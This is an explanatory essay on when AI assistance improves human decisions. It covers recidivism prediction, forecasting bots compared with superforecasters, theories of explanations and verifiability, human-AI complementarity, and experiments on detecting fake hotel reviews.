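| Outcome | Base rate | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS |
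|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest for any crime | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% |
| Rearrest for a violent crime | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% |

Feedback made little difference to predictions of rearrest in general but a large difference to predictions of rearrest for violent crime. However, someone who predicted that no defendant would be rearrested for violence would also have scored 89%. People without feedback overestimated the risk, even though the experimenters repeatedly told them the base rate. Those with feedback may have improved mainly by saying "no" more often, without becoming much better at recognising which defendants were dangerous.

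Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how well participants without feedback ranked defendants by risk. In one dataset, 9% of people later returned to prison, and the descriptions included criminal history and other factors such as employment and drug use. The half that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of the people who returned to prison, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The riskier half contained 74% of them when ranked by the LSI-R, an established risk tool, and 80% when ranked by a statistical model that the researchers fitted to the data.

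This richer information did little to improve participants' rankings, but it improved the statistical model's. That would be expected if people find it hard to combine many weak cues. All the participants were laypeople, so the results do not show how well judges would do.

Low predictability also limited the statistical models. On the data from Dressel and Farid's experiment, the researchers' own model was right about only 68% of defendants. Some causes of rearrest are missing from the records, and others, such as losing a job after release, have not happened yet when the judge decides.

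### When people become skilled

Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments from "wicked" ones. In a kind environment, people quickly and reliably find out whether their judgements were right, as the participants with feedback did. In a wicked one, they find out late, only in some cases, or not at all. Lin and colleagues consider most of the justice system wicked. A judge may never hear that a released defendant was rearrested, and nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

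In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuition of experienced firefighters, agreed that skilled intuition requires stable relationships between cues and outcomes, and enough practice and feedback to learn them. Their argument, like Aamodt and Custer's results on lie detection, implies that confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has this skill.

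Experience alone does not meet these conditions. After accounting for differences in predictability, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their own judgement more consistently than novices but were no more accurate overall.

Outcome feedback may not be enough either. In tasks where people practised, their accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 between the first and last rounds, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback contributed to the improvement. A likely reason is that single outcomes are misleading when chance plays a large part. For example, a judge who correctly considers a defendant low-risk may draw the wrong lesson if that defendant is rearrested. Telling people how the cues relate to the outcome was more effective.

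Weather forecasters meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions because they have informative measurements and learn the answer within a day. Karelaia and Hogarth cite a 1997 study of weather forecasters by Stewart, Roebber and Bosart as an example of "incredibly accurate" performance. Their example of "abysmal" performance is a 1972 study by Einhorn, in which pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The pathologists' ratings of the disease's severity did not predict how long the patients survived. Both tasks had a ground truth that did not depend on anyone's opinion, but a pathologist may wait years to learn how long a patient lived, or may never find out.

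### Forecasting world events

Political and economic events are harder to forecast than the weather because many have no close precedent. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, people give probabilities for events such as a company filing to sell shares by a certain date. Each question has a deadline and a scoring rule, so regular participants get clear feedback, though it sometimes takes months. Researchers call the best of those with long records of accuracy superforecasters, and Metaculus pays forecasters with strong records to compete as professionals. Their success shows that people can do well at this discovery task, but not that practice would make everyone good at it, since the organisers chose them for their results.

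Until recently, professional forecasters were clearly better than AI. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best forecasting bots, AI systems that predict without human help. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 points in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot that summer. Only the best bots have caught up, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

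Superforecasters have lost their lead on ForecastBench, a separate test. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One AI system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. These questions concern one-off events more often than do questions about regularly published data, such as economic statistics, where AI might be expected to do well because looking up past figures helps. The comparison is less certain because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

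In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he concludes that they have come close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the standings he cites are public. On 20 August 2026, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and bots held five of the top ten places.

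The performance gap in forecasting thus depends heavily on which people the AI is compared with, even though the ground truth is equally external in every case. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's own results and outside research, bots forecast better than the public and about as well as active forecasters. A researcher who recruited members of the public would find the AI clearly ahead, while one who recruited professionals in the summer of 2026 would have found that it had almost no lead. A year earlier, the professionals would have been well ahead.

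### What follows from an external ground truth

In emulation tasks, people usually have the information that determines the correct answer. Annotators decide whether a document is about sport by reading it, so anyone else who reads it has much the same information. Tasks with an external ground truth don't guarantee this. A defendant's file, for example, may not contain the causes of what the defendant will do. Some of these tasks are still predictable. The moon and the sun cause the tides regardless of what anyone thinks, and sailors can look up the times of next month's high tides.

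Emulation tasks can also involve weak cues. A single pixel tells us almost nothing about whether a photograph shows a train, but human vision combines thousands of pixels effortlessly. People have no comparable ability to combine the entries in a criminal record. Lai and colleagues' remark about what is innate to human intelligence best fits this difficulty, and it concerns human abilities more than the source of the ground truth.

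When the ground truth is external, people need feedback to learn it. An office worker who sorts documents already knows what counts as sport and can ask colleagues about doubtful cases. A judge cannot learn who reoffends by asking other judges, because they may all be wrong in the same way. Feedback is not guaranteed, however. A weather forecaster gets it the next day, but a judge may never get it.

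When the ground truth is external, a valid pattern can also look implausible, because outside processes need not agree with people's task intuition. In an emulation task, a pattern that leads to answers people reject is wrong by definition. It is less clear how often people miss valid patterns in discovery tasks. The high matching in the lens-model studies suggests that task intuition is often sound, at least for the cues that researchers chose to record.

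How much AI can help can therefore vary widely between discovery tasks. If even the best use of the information predicts little, the AI will not be much more accurate than people. Its advantage is likely to be largest where many weak cues together predict the outcome well, people rarely learn whether they were right, and there are records from which an AI can learn.

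## Theories of when AI assistance can improve a decision

An AI may predict an outcome better than people can, but it improves their decisions only if they use its output well. Experiments on whether explanations help people do this have had mixed results, and there are several theories of why. One builds on the distinction between discovery and emulation tasks, while others focus on how easily people can check an answer or on whether the person and the AI have different information.

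### What people can understand about a task and an AI

Chen and colleagues examined 32 papers that measured how explanations affected people's understanding. The papers used many measures, but all of them concerned at least one of three functions of the input X, such as a defendant's file:

- The task decision boundary, f, gives the correct answer, Y = f(X).
- The model decision boundary, g, gives the AI's prediction, Ŷ = g(X).
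- The model error, z, gives 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a particular input, Z = z(X).

People have only approximations of these functions, which Chen and colleagues write as fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ. A judge has a view of what a particular defendant will do (Yᴴ), a guess at what the AI will predict (Ŷᴴ) and a belief about whether the AI is wrong (Zᴴ). All three depend on the judge's task intuition (H), such as the belief that older people reoffend less, and this intuition can be mistaken.

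The last element, E, is the explanation. Chen and colleagues assume that it comes from g alone, as most feature-importance explanations do. Such an explanation may show that a defendant's earlier arrests raised the predicted risk, but it contains no further evidence about what the defendant will do.

### Emulation tasks when people see the prediction

In an emulation task, as Chen and colleagues define it, people always know the correct answer, so Yᴴ = Y. If they also see the AI's prediction, then Ŷᴴ = Ŷ. They can compare the two and see whether the AI is wrong. If square brackets stand for 1 when the statement inside them is true and 0 when it is false, then:

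Zᴴ = [Yᴴ ≠ Ŷᴴ] = [Y ≠ Ŷ] = Z

For example, an office worker who can see that a document is about sport knows that the label "politics" is wrong. An explanation might show why the AI made the mistake, but the worker needs neither the explanation nor the prediction to choose the right label, so the assistance gain is zero.

A judge who sees a prediction about a defendant, by contrast, doesn't know Y and therefore doesn't know Z. The judge's decisions could still improve in two ways. The judge might become better at spotting the AI's mistakes, or the prediction might directly change the judge's view of the defendant without giving any insight into those mistakes. Chen and colleagues point out that experimental data cannot separate these possibilities without further assumptions. Higher accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that people have learned when to trust an AI.

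### Two theorems about explanations

Theorem 1 covers people who do not see the AI's prediction. An explanation derived from g alone can improve their understanding of the model decision boundary; that is, it can raise the correlation between Ŷᴴ and Ŷ.

The proof uses a causal diagram. Without an explanation, a person's guess about the prediction is independent of the actual prediction once X is fixed, because nothing else connects them. An explanation adds a connection because g determines both the prediction Ŷ and the explanation E, which the person sees. For example, someone who sees the word "basketball" highlighted may guess that the AI chose the label "sport". An explanation can add this connection in both discovery and emulation tasks.

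Theorem 2 covers people who see the prediction, as they do in most AI-assisted decisions. An explanation derived from g alone cannot improve their understanding of the task decision boundary or the model error beyond what the prediction provides. That is, it cannot further raise the correlation between Yᴴ and Y or between Zᴴ and Z. Chen and colleagues prove this without assuming any task intuition in discovery tasks.

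For emulation tasks, the proof is immediate, because people already know both Y and Z. For discovery tasks, it rests on the fact that E is computed from g without access to the correct answer. Once X and g are fixed, E is therefore independent of Y and Z:

E ⊥ (Y, Z) | X, g

Chen and colleagues also assume that Ŷ is the best prediction g can make for X, so an explanation cannot contain useful information that the AI failed to use in its prediction. People with no intuition about the task therefore have no basis for overruling the AI and do best by always following it.

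People who always follow the AI are exactly as accurate as it is, but complementary performance requires them to be more accurate. Complementary performance is therefore impossible in discovery tasks without some assumption about human intuition (Corollary 2.1). If an AI is right about 68 of 100 defendants, a judge with no intuition about reoffending can expect to get at most 68 right, however good the explanations are.

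Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who has to sort texts by topic but understands no human language. If the AI highlights "basketball" and answers "sport", the alien can learn that the AI connects the two. But because the alien doesn't know what "basketball" means, it can't tell whether the connection makes sense, so the highlighting doesn't help it decide whether the AI is right.

### Activating and expanding intuition

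Explanations can still help people who have some task intuition. One way is by prompting them to check the AI against knowledge they already have. They may notice that the AI used irrelevant information, or used relevant information in the wrong way. For example, a judge may believe that education makes reoffending less likely. If an explanation shows that the AI rated a defendant as high-risk because of a university degree, the judge has a reason to doubt the prediction. If such doubts tend to be justified, Zᴴ becomes correlated with Z, and the judge can correct some of the AI's errors.

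In Chen and colleagues' experiment on predicting income, people agreed with the AI more often when its explanations matched their intuitions, but such agreement is useful only if the intuitions are sound.

The other way is by expanding intuition. An explanation may lead people to discover a pattern, which they can apply to later cases. Chen and colleagues' example is the link between the word "Chicago" and fake hotel reviews. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they use "Chicago" as an example of a word that people recognise as irrelevant, so a model's use of it suggests that its prediction is wrong.

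The two uses of the example conflict when an AI relies on a pattern that looks odd. Activated intuition leads people to reject the prediction, but they can expand their intuition only if they take the pattern seriously. The explanation does not show which response is right, because it comes from g alone.

### How far the theorems apply

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 2 makes strong assumptions, including that people are perfect at emulation tasks, so its proof does not cover cases where they make careless mistakes. Suppose an office worker hurriedly mislabels 5 of 100 documents, and an AI mislabels 10 others. If the worker rereads every document on which they disagree and labels it correctly the second time, all 100 labels will be right. The AI helps by showing the worker which documents to recheck, and it doesn't need to explain its labels.

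The assumption that explanations come from the model alone also has exceptions. If an AI quotes an encyclopaedia when answering a trivia question, the quotation is evidence about the correct answer as well as about the AI. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend adding information about f and z to explanations. For example, developers could report how often the AI has been right when it relied on a particular word.

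The theorem's claim about model error seems too strong when an AI gives reliable confidence scores. Even an alien with no intuition about the task could learn from the scores that the AI is wrong more often when its confidence is 55% than when it is 99%. But if there are only two possible answers, the alien should still follow a prediction that is 55% likely to be right, so the theorem's conclusion about complementary performance still holds in this case.

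A further assumption is that people can rationally use all the information available to them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, show what happens if this is taken to its limit. They imagine an ideal agent that knows how every possible input relates to the outcome and always chooses the best action. Let R be the agent's expected score with the information in brackets. If the agent sees everything that the AI sees, then:

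R(X, Ŷ, E) = R(X, Ŷ) = R(X)

Neither the prediction nor the explanation has any value to this agent. The proof uses the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that processing information cannot make it more useful to an ideal decision maker. The AI computes its prediction from X, and the explanation comes from X and the prediction, so neither adds any information to X.

Explanations therefore cannot help Chen and colleagues' alien, who has no intuition about the task, or the ideal agent, who has nothing left to learn. They can help only people in between, who know something about the task but cannot extract all the information in the input. Most people who have to combine the many weak cues in a criminal record are in that position.

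Guo and colleagues use the ideal agent to estimate how much people's decisions on a task could improve. They reanalysed two experiments, one in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and another in which they judged whether product reviews were favourable. Without explanations, people's judgements about fake reviews captured only about a fifth of the value that an ideal agent could have obtained from the text. Highlighting influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the experiment on favourable reviews, the explanations contained little information that people had not already used, and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

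This contrast fits the claim that assistance helps less in emulation tasks. But highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points, so the information in the explanations cannot account for the whole benefit. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including their participants and AI systems.

### Verifiability

A rival theory concerns verifiability, or how easily a person can check that a proposed answer is correct. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They think it matters much less whether an explanation accurately describes how the AI reached that answer.

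Their main example is an AI that determines whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer, so the AI has saved no work. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer science has many problems of this kind, in which finding a solution can take an enormous number of steps but checking one is quick.

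An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly, assisted by an AI that is right about only 10%. If the person can recognise every correct answer from the AI and otherwise relies on their own judgement, the team's expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, which is higher than either would achieve alone. The calculation assumes that the person is as accurate on the images the AI gets wrong as on the rest.

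Whether a person can use an explanation to check an AI's answer depends more on the question than on the type of explanation. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one exit does not show that the others are farther away. Even in the simpler maze, a line that crosses a wall shows only that this route fails, since another may exist. If the AI highlights "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopaedia, a reader can confirm where he was born, but a few highlighted enthusiastic phrases in a film review are not enough to confirm that the reviewer liked the film.

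Many discovery tasks allow little verification of any kind. When a judge decides bail, for example, no explanation can let them check what the defendant will do later.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of being right. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

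Showing the route reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 × 50 squares. It made no clear difference in the 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the 25 × 25 ones. In further experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when participants could earn more for correct answers. People may therefore follow wrong advice partly because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort.

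The maze results are compatible with the theorems. A highlighted route adds no information to the maze, so an ideal agent would not need it. People benefit because checking a route takes less work than searching for one. They also have the necessary task intuition, since they know that a route cannot pass through walls. Fok and Weld accept that verification requires such knowledge. Chen and colleagues' framework does not account for the effort of thinking, even though someone who knows exactly what makes an answer correct can still need several minutes to find it.

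The two theories disagree more about activated intuition. Fok and Weld doubt that people can often use an explanation to spot an AI's mistakes. An AI may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, or reach the right answer for a bad reason. Even someone who correctly rejects the AI's answer may have to solve the problem from the beginning.

Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without letting people verify the AI's answer, because it may draw attention to a part of the input that people can interpret better than the AI. The benefit of highlighting words in fake reviews seems to support this objection, since highlighted words cannot prove that a review is fake. But Guo and colleagues measured whether people did better with explanations than without them, while Fok and Weld's claim is about complementary performance, so both could be right.

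### Comparing verifiability with the source of the answer

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. For each, they record whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the team achieved complementary performance. They name each task but not where its labels came from, so sorting the results by source of ground truth takes some judgement. For instance, questions about long texts count below as human judgement because Chen and colleagues class reading comprehension as emulation.

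| Source of the correct answer | Tasks | Complementary performance with verifiable explanations | Complementary performance even without explanations | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome or measurement that people cannot check when deciding | Bail, lending, reoffending, income, stock prices, apartment prices, fake reviews, fraud, fat in food, forest cover, sepsis treatment | 0 | 0 | 16 |
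| Human judgement | Images, sentiment, toxicity, kitchen rules, questions about long texts | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Recorded facts, logic or fixed rules | Trivia, Wikipedia questions, exam questions, logical reasoning, mazes | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The distinction between discovery and emulation does not explain this pattern well. Like the tasks in the top row, those in the bottom row have external answers, since nobody's opinion can change whether a route crosses a wall or where Einstein was born. If all tasks with external answers count as discovery tasks, then discovery tasks account for four of the five successes with verifiable explanations, but also for 16 of the 21 failures.

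Verifiability better separates the cases where AI assistance helps from those where it doesn't. When deciding, a person can check a route or an encyclopaedia entry, but not what a defendant will do or what a stranger earns. Verifiability may also explain why two studies that asked people questions about long texts had opposite results. In the study where assistance helped, people could interact with the AI to get its explanations, while the other study gave them a fixed rationale.

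However, the match between verifiability and complementary performance is weaker evidence than it appears, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results of the experiments they were classifying were already available. In a stronger test, raters would judge the explanations before anyone knew how the teams had performed.

The distinction helps explain the three results in which teams achieved complementary performance even without explanations. Two came from tasks with human labels, sentiment analysis and image classification. People who can read a review or recognise an object can compare the AI's answer with their own impression, so the prediction may be all they need. Chen and colleagues' analysis of emulation tasks reaches the same conclusion. The third result came from logical reasoning, where people can also work out the answer from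 the information given.

The distinction also allows for people learning new patterns from an AI and using them in later cases, which verifiability leaves out. People may become better at predicting reoffending even if they cannot verify any single prediction. The table also does not show how much AI assistance improves decisions. A judge who cannot check any of the AI's predictions may still do better by following an AI that is more accurate than the judge, and the original claim about discovery and emulation concerned such gains.

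### Different information and different abilities

A human-AI team can also do better than either member alone because the two get different cases right. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace such differences to two sources. One is information asymmetry, where the person and the AI have access to different facts. For example, a radiologist can talk to a patient, while the AI has only the scan. The other is capability asymmetry, where they process the same facts differently.

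Suppose an AI gets 13 of 25 cases wrong and a person gets 15 wrong, including 5 that the AI also gets wrong. The person could then correct 8 of the AI's errors. If the team chose the right answer whenever either had it, it would make only 5 errors. To avoid those as well, the person and the AI would have to combine their information into an answer that neither had reached alone. The potential gain from choosing between their answers depends on which cases each gets wrong, not just how many. If the person got the same 13 cases wrong as the AI and 2 more, their overall accuracy would be unchanged, but choosing between their answers could not improve on the AI.

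Hemmer and colleagues tested information asymmetry by asking 101 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. The AI used facts such as the size and location of each house. All participants saw these facts, and some also saw a photograph of the house that the AI did not receive. The table gives the average error.

| | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
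| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| People with the AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People with photographs did significantly better with the AI than the AI did alone. Without photographs, the difference was not statistically significant. People who were much less accurate than the AI could therefore still improve on it if they had useful information it lacked.

The experiment on capability asymmetry used distorted photographs of everyday objects. The 144 participants worked with one of two AI systems, each of which misclassified about 27% of the test images. The researchers had trained one to do well on images that people found difficult. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time. Their error rate fell to 25% with the ordinary AI and to 15% with the specially trained one. Participants working alone were right on 93% of the images that the specially trained AI misclassified, compared with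 24% of those that the ordinary one misclassified.

Predicting house prices is a discovery task and recognising objects in images is an emulation task, yet human-AI teams achieved complementary performance in both. The image experiment is more surprising because team results differed between two AI systems that were equally accurate and shared the same source of ground truth. The results differed because the systems made different errors. Distorting the images helped because it caused people to make mistakes on a task they normally do almost perfectly.

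### When the person and the AI share information

Different information helps only if people combine it sensibly. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Amin, Bennouna and colleagues divide the effect of assistance into two parts:

assistance gain = marginal value of the AI's information − penalty for using it badly

The marginal value is what an ideal decision maker would gain by adding the AI's information to the person's own. If the penalty is larger than this value, assistance makes decisions worse.

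One cause of such a penalty is correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rely on the same evidence. Suppose a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag the disease using independent evidence, the probability rises to 83.1%. But if the AI merely repeats the doctor's reading of the same scan, the probability is still 6.5%, and a doctor who treated the AI's agreement as independent evidence would wrongly put it at 83.1%.

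Amin and colleagues measure overlap as λ, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. For example, a valuer might estimate house prices from ten equally informative clues, with help from an AI that has five. The valuer sees the AI's overall estimate but not its separate clues. Errors here are average squared errors, scaled so that always guessing the average price gives an error of 1. If each clue adds 0.1 to an estimate's precision, which is 1 divided by its error, the valuer's error is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 and the AI's is 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.667.

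If the valuer treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, the formula for the team's error is:

1/T + 2λa/T²

Here, a is the precision that the AI's clues add (0.5), and T is the total precision that the valuer believes the combined estimate has (1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5). If four of the AI's five clues are also among the valuer's ten, λ is 0.8 and the error is 0.4 + 0.128 = 0.528. If only one is, λ is 0.2 and the error is 0.4 + 0.032 = 0.432.

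| Average squared error | One shared clue | Four shared clues |
|---|---|---|
| Valuer alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Valuer with AI, allowing for overlap | 0.430 | 0.493 |
| Valuer with AI, ignoring overlap | 0.432 | 0.528 |

The same AI improves the valuer's estimates when the two share one clue and makes them worse when they share four. With one shared clue, the AI's information is worth 0.070, and ignoring the overlap subtracts only 0.002. With four, the information is worth 0.007, and ignoring the overlap subtracts 0.035 because the valuer counts most of the AI's evidence twice.

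Amin and colleagues show that even a weak AI helps people who ignore the overlap between its information and their own, if less than half of its information is redundant. If more than half is redundant, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a sufficiently strong one helps. As the AI improves, it eventually does better alone than with someone who ignores the overlap. The AI's information never harms the decisions of an ideal decision maker.

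Another reason to expect small gains in emulation tasks is overlap. For example, an office worker and an AI read the same document, and the AI has learned from labels produced by similar readers. In a discovery task, the AI may have learned from thousands of outcomes that the person never saw. But overlap can also be high in discovery tasks, such as when a judge and an AI both rely mainly on a defendant's earlier arrests. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap in a given field stays roughly constant as AI improves, as long as the AI keeps using the same sources. They leave measuring overlap in real fields to future research.

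## Experiments on discovery tasks with lay participants

The puzzle about the word "Chicago" comes from experiments in which people read a hotel review and judged whether its writer had stayed at the hotel. Anyone who books hotels can attempt this discovery task, so online participants can represent the people who face it in real life more credibly than they could represent judges or doctors.

### How researchers obtained fake reviews

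People outside a review site don't know which of its reviews are fake, and often the people who run it don't either. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, therefore commissioned fake reviews. They paid 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, one dollar each to review one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. Each worker saw the hotel's name and website and was told to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a favourable review that sounded like a guest's.

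For comparison, the researchers took 400 five-star reviews of the same hotels from TripAdvisor. They left out reviews by first-time authors, which were more likely to be fake, and chose reviews about as long as the workers' fake ones. A 2013 extension added negative reviews, bringing the dataset to 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews.

The ground truth is external, but it is still a proxy label for fraud on real websites, because professional fakers may write differently from people who were paid a dollar and spent an average of eight minutes inventing a stay.

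Three student volunteers judged 160 of the reviews and were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time. Only the best did clearly better than chance. One called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake, although half were. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs was right about 90% of the time, even on reviews of hotels that were not in its training data.

### Is the "Chicago" pattern real?

"Chicago" topped the classifier's list of signs of a fake review, followed by words such as "my", "luxury", "vacation" and "husband". Signs of a genuine review included "location", "floor", "bathroom" and "small". Ott and colleagues suggest that liars struggle to invent spatial details, so they write about things outside the hotel, such as their companions or the reason for their trip.

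This explanation is plausible, but a person who sees "Chicago" highlighted in one review cannot test it. Only a comparison of many labelled reviews could show that the word is more common in fakes. General knowledge about lying can also mislead. Earlier psychological studies had found that liars say "I" less often than truthful people, but the fake hotel reviews contained it more often, perhaps because their writers wanted to stress that they had been there. A participant who knew the earlier research would have had good reason to reject a pattern that held in this dataset.

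The 1,600 reviews were all of Chicago hotels, so they could not show whether the pattern held elsewhere. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a classifier on the Chicago reviews and tested it on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. Its F1-score, which penalises both missed fakes and false alarms, was 0.70, compared with 0.88 for similar classifiers tested on Chicago reviews.

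The word did not transfer well to the other three cities, but those cities' own names were among the strongest signs of a fake there. Qu and colleagues also had language models propose broader patterns that might explain the predictive words, such as that fake reviews tend to name the hotel and its city. Adding a measure of how well each review fitted these patterns raised the classifier's accuracy in the new cities from 74.0% to 77.9%. The patterns alone achieved 71.7%, so they complemented the words but could not replace them.

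"Chicago" is therefore partly an accident of the dataset and partly a sign of a more general pattern. It is uncertain how general that pattern is, because paid workers also wrote the fake reviews for the other cities. Those workers may have repeated a hotel's name because they had just read it in their instructions, and an experienced fraudster might not repeat it.

Lai and colleagues point out that "Chicago" in a review of a New York hotel could be a specific comparison with an earlier trip, which would suggest that the review is genuine. A person who understood why the word mattered could correct an AI that applied the pattern mechanically, while someone who had only memorised the word would repeat the AI's mistake.

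### Predictions, highlights and claims about accuracy

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) varied how much help each group of participants got with these reviews. Their AI was a linear classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It was right on about 87% of 320 reviews that were not in its training data. Each group had 80 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker looked at three labelled examples and then judged 20 of the 320 reviews.

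| Help shown with each review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| AI's prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews with known answers | 69.7% |
| Prediction and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Other groups saw highlighted words without a prediction. This improved their accuracy only slightly, and Lai and Tan suspect that even this improvement depended on the three labelled examples. One participant noticed that "my" and "I" kept appearing in the fake example and looked for them in later reviews.

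The largest assistance gain was 23.5 percentage points, about two-thirds of the 36-point performance gap. No group came close to complementary performance. Participants who saw predictions and highlighted words followed 78.7% of the AI's predictions and were right 72.5% of the time. Since each review had two possible answers, these figures imply that in every 100 reviews they accepted about 69 of the AI's 87 correct predictions and about 10 of its 13 wrong ones. They did worse than the AI alone because they rejected about 18 correct predictions and only about 3 wrong ones.

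Overreliance was therefore common in the few cases where the AI was wrong, but the team scored below the AI because participants rejected correct predictions, which lost them far more. Participants followed correct predictions only slightly more often (about 79% of the time) than wrong ones (about 74%), so the highlights did little to show them which predictions to reject.

Other results also suggest that the participants' trust depended little on the quality of the advice. When Lai and Tan highlighted words at random, participants followed the AI more often than when they saw the prediction alone, though less often than with real highlights. People who read a false statement that the AI was about 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on a question with two answers, still followed it more than people who read nothing about its accuracy. Adding that the AI was "correct 5 out of 10 times"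 removed this effect.

The false statement made people more accurate because the AI was right 87% of the time. The same display would have harmed their decisions if the AI had been worse.

### Teaching people the patterns in advance

If people cannot make sense of highlighted words while they are deciding, teaching them the patterns beforehand might help. Lai and colleagues tested tutorials based on this idea in 2020. They ran three experiments, each with 480 Mechanical Turk workers in six groups of 80, and each worker again judged 20 reviews.

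The first experiment tested tutorials without other help. One group read six guidelines based on published research, such as that fake reviews contain more superlatives. Three groups each worked through ten training reviews. For each review, participants guessed whether it was fake, then saw the correct answer, the AI's prediction and the words that had influenced the prediction. One of these groups received random reviews, another received reviews an algorithm had chosen to cover as many important words as possible, and the third received reviews a different algorithm had chosen to repeat important words at intervals, as language courses do with vocabulary. A fifth group received both the guidelines and the reviews that repeated important words, and a control group received no training.

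Accuracy after the tutorials was about 60%, compared with about 51% for the unaided participants in Lai and Tan's experiment. Chosen examples were no more effective than random ones. Only the groups with guidelines alone or random examples did significantly better than the control group. Of the participants who received both guidelines and examples, 90% found the tutorial useful, the highest share of any group, but their improvement over the control group was not statistically significant.

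Interviews with 16 engineering students help explain the small effect. All 12 who saw examples were confused about why particular words indicated a fake review, and most of them resorted to memorising the words. "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive," one recited. Others invented reasons, including one who decided that nobody would bother to write a long genuine review.

In the second experiment, all participants took the combined tutorial, and five of the six groups also received help with each review. Highlighting the ten most important words in one colour made no significant difference. Participants' accuracy rose from about 60% to about 70% when the highlighting was green for signs of a genuine review and red for signs of a fake one. Participants who also saw the AI's prediction, the guidelines and a statement of the AI's accuracy did slightly better, but the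 further improvement was not significant. The AI alone was right 86.3% of the time.

Lai and colleagues found this encouraging, because people with coloured highlights did about as well as people with predictions and could still form their own view. But participants may instead have inferred the AI's prediction from the colours. A linear classifier adds up the weights of the words in a review, so the AI probably classified a review with mostly dark red highlights as fake.

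In the first experiment, only 2 of 480 people beat the AI on their own 20 reviews, but in the second, 26 of the 320 people with coloured highlights did (8.1%). Lai and colleagues saw this as a hopeful sign for teams that outperform AI, but luck could explain nearly all of these cases. A person with a true accuracy of 70% would beat an AI with a true accuracy of 86.3% on about 7% of sets of 20 reviews if their errors were independent.

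### Why a simpler model's explanations helped more

The third experiment compared highlights from the linear classifier with highlights from BERT, a neural network that was then among the best available for many language tasks. BERT was more accurate, at 90.9%. Participants saw highlighted words but no predictions, and half first took a tutorial based on the same model.

People did best with the linear classifier's highlights, reaching about 70% accuracy after a tutorial. They did worse with highlights from LIME, a method that approximates BERT's behaviour around one review with a linear model, and worst with highlights from BERT's attention values, its internal weights on the words of the text. Tutorials helped with all three.

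The likely reason is that the linear classifier's explanations are more consistent. It gives "Chicago" the same weight in every review, so a person who sees the word several times can learn what it indicates. BERT weighs each word in context, so a word that matters in one review may not matter in the next. Lai and others had earlier found that deep models gave less consistent explanations than linear ones. Attention values had the further disadvantage of showing how much a word matters but not whether it suggests a genuine or fake review.

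People can therefore learn less from a more accurate AI. The experiment doesn't show which AI would give better advice, because someone who followed BERT's predictions would have been right more often than someone who followed the linear classifier's.

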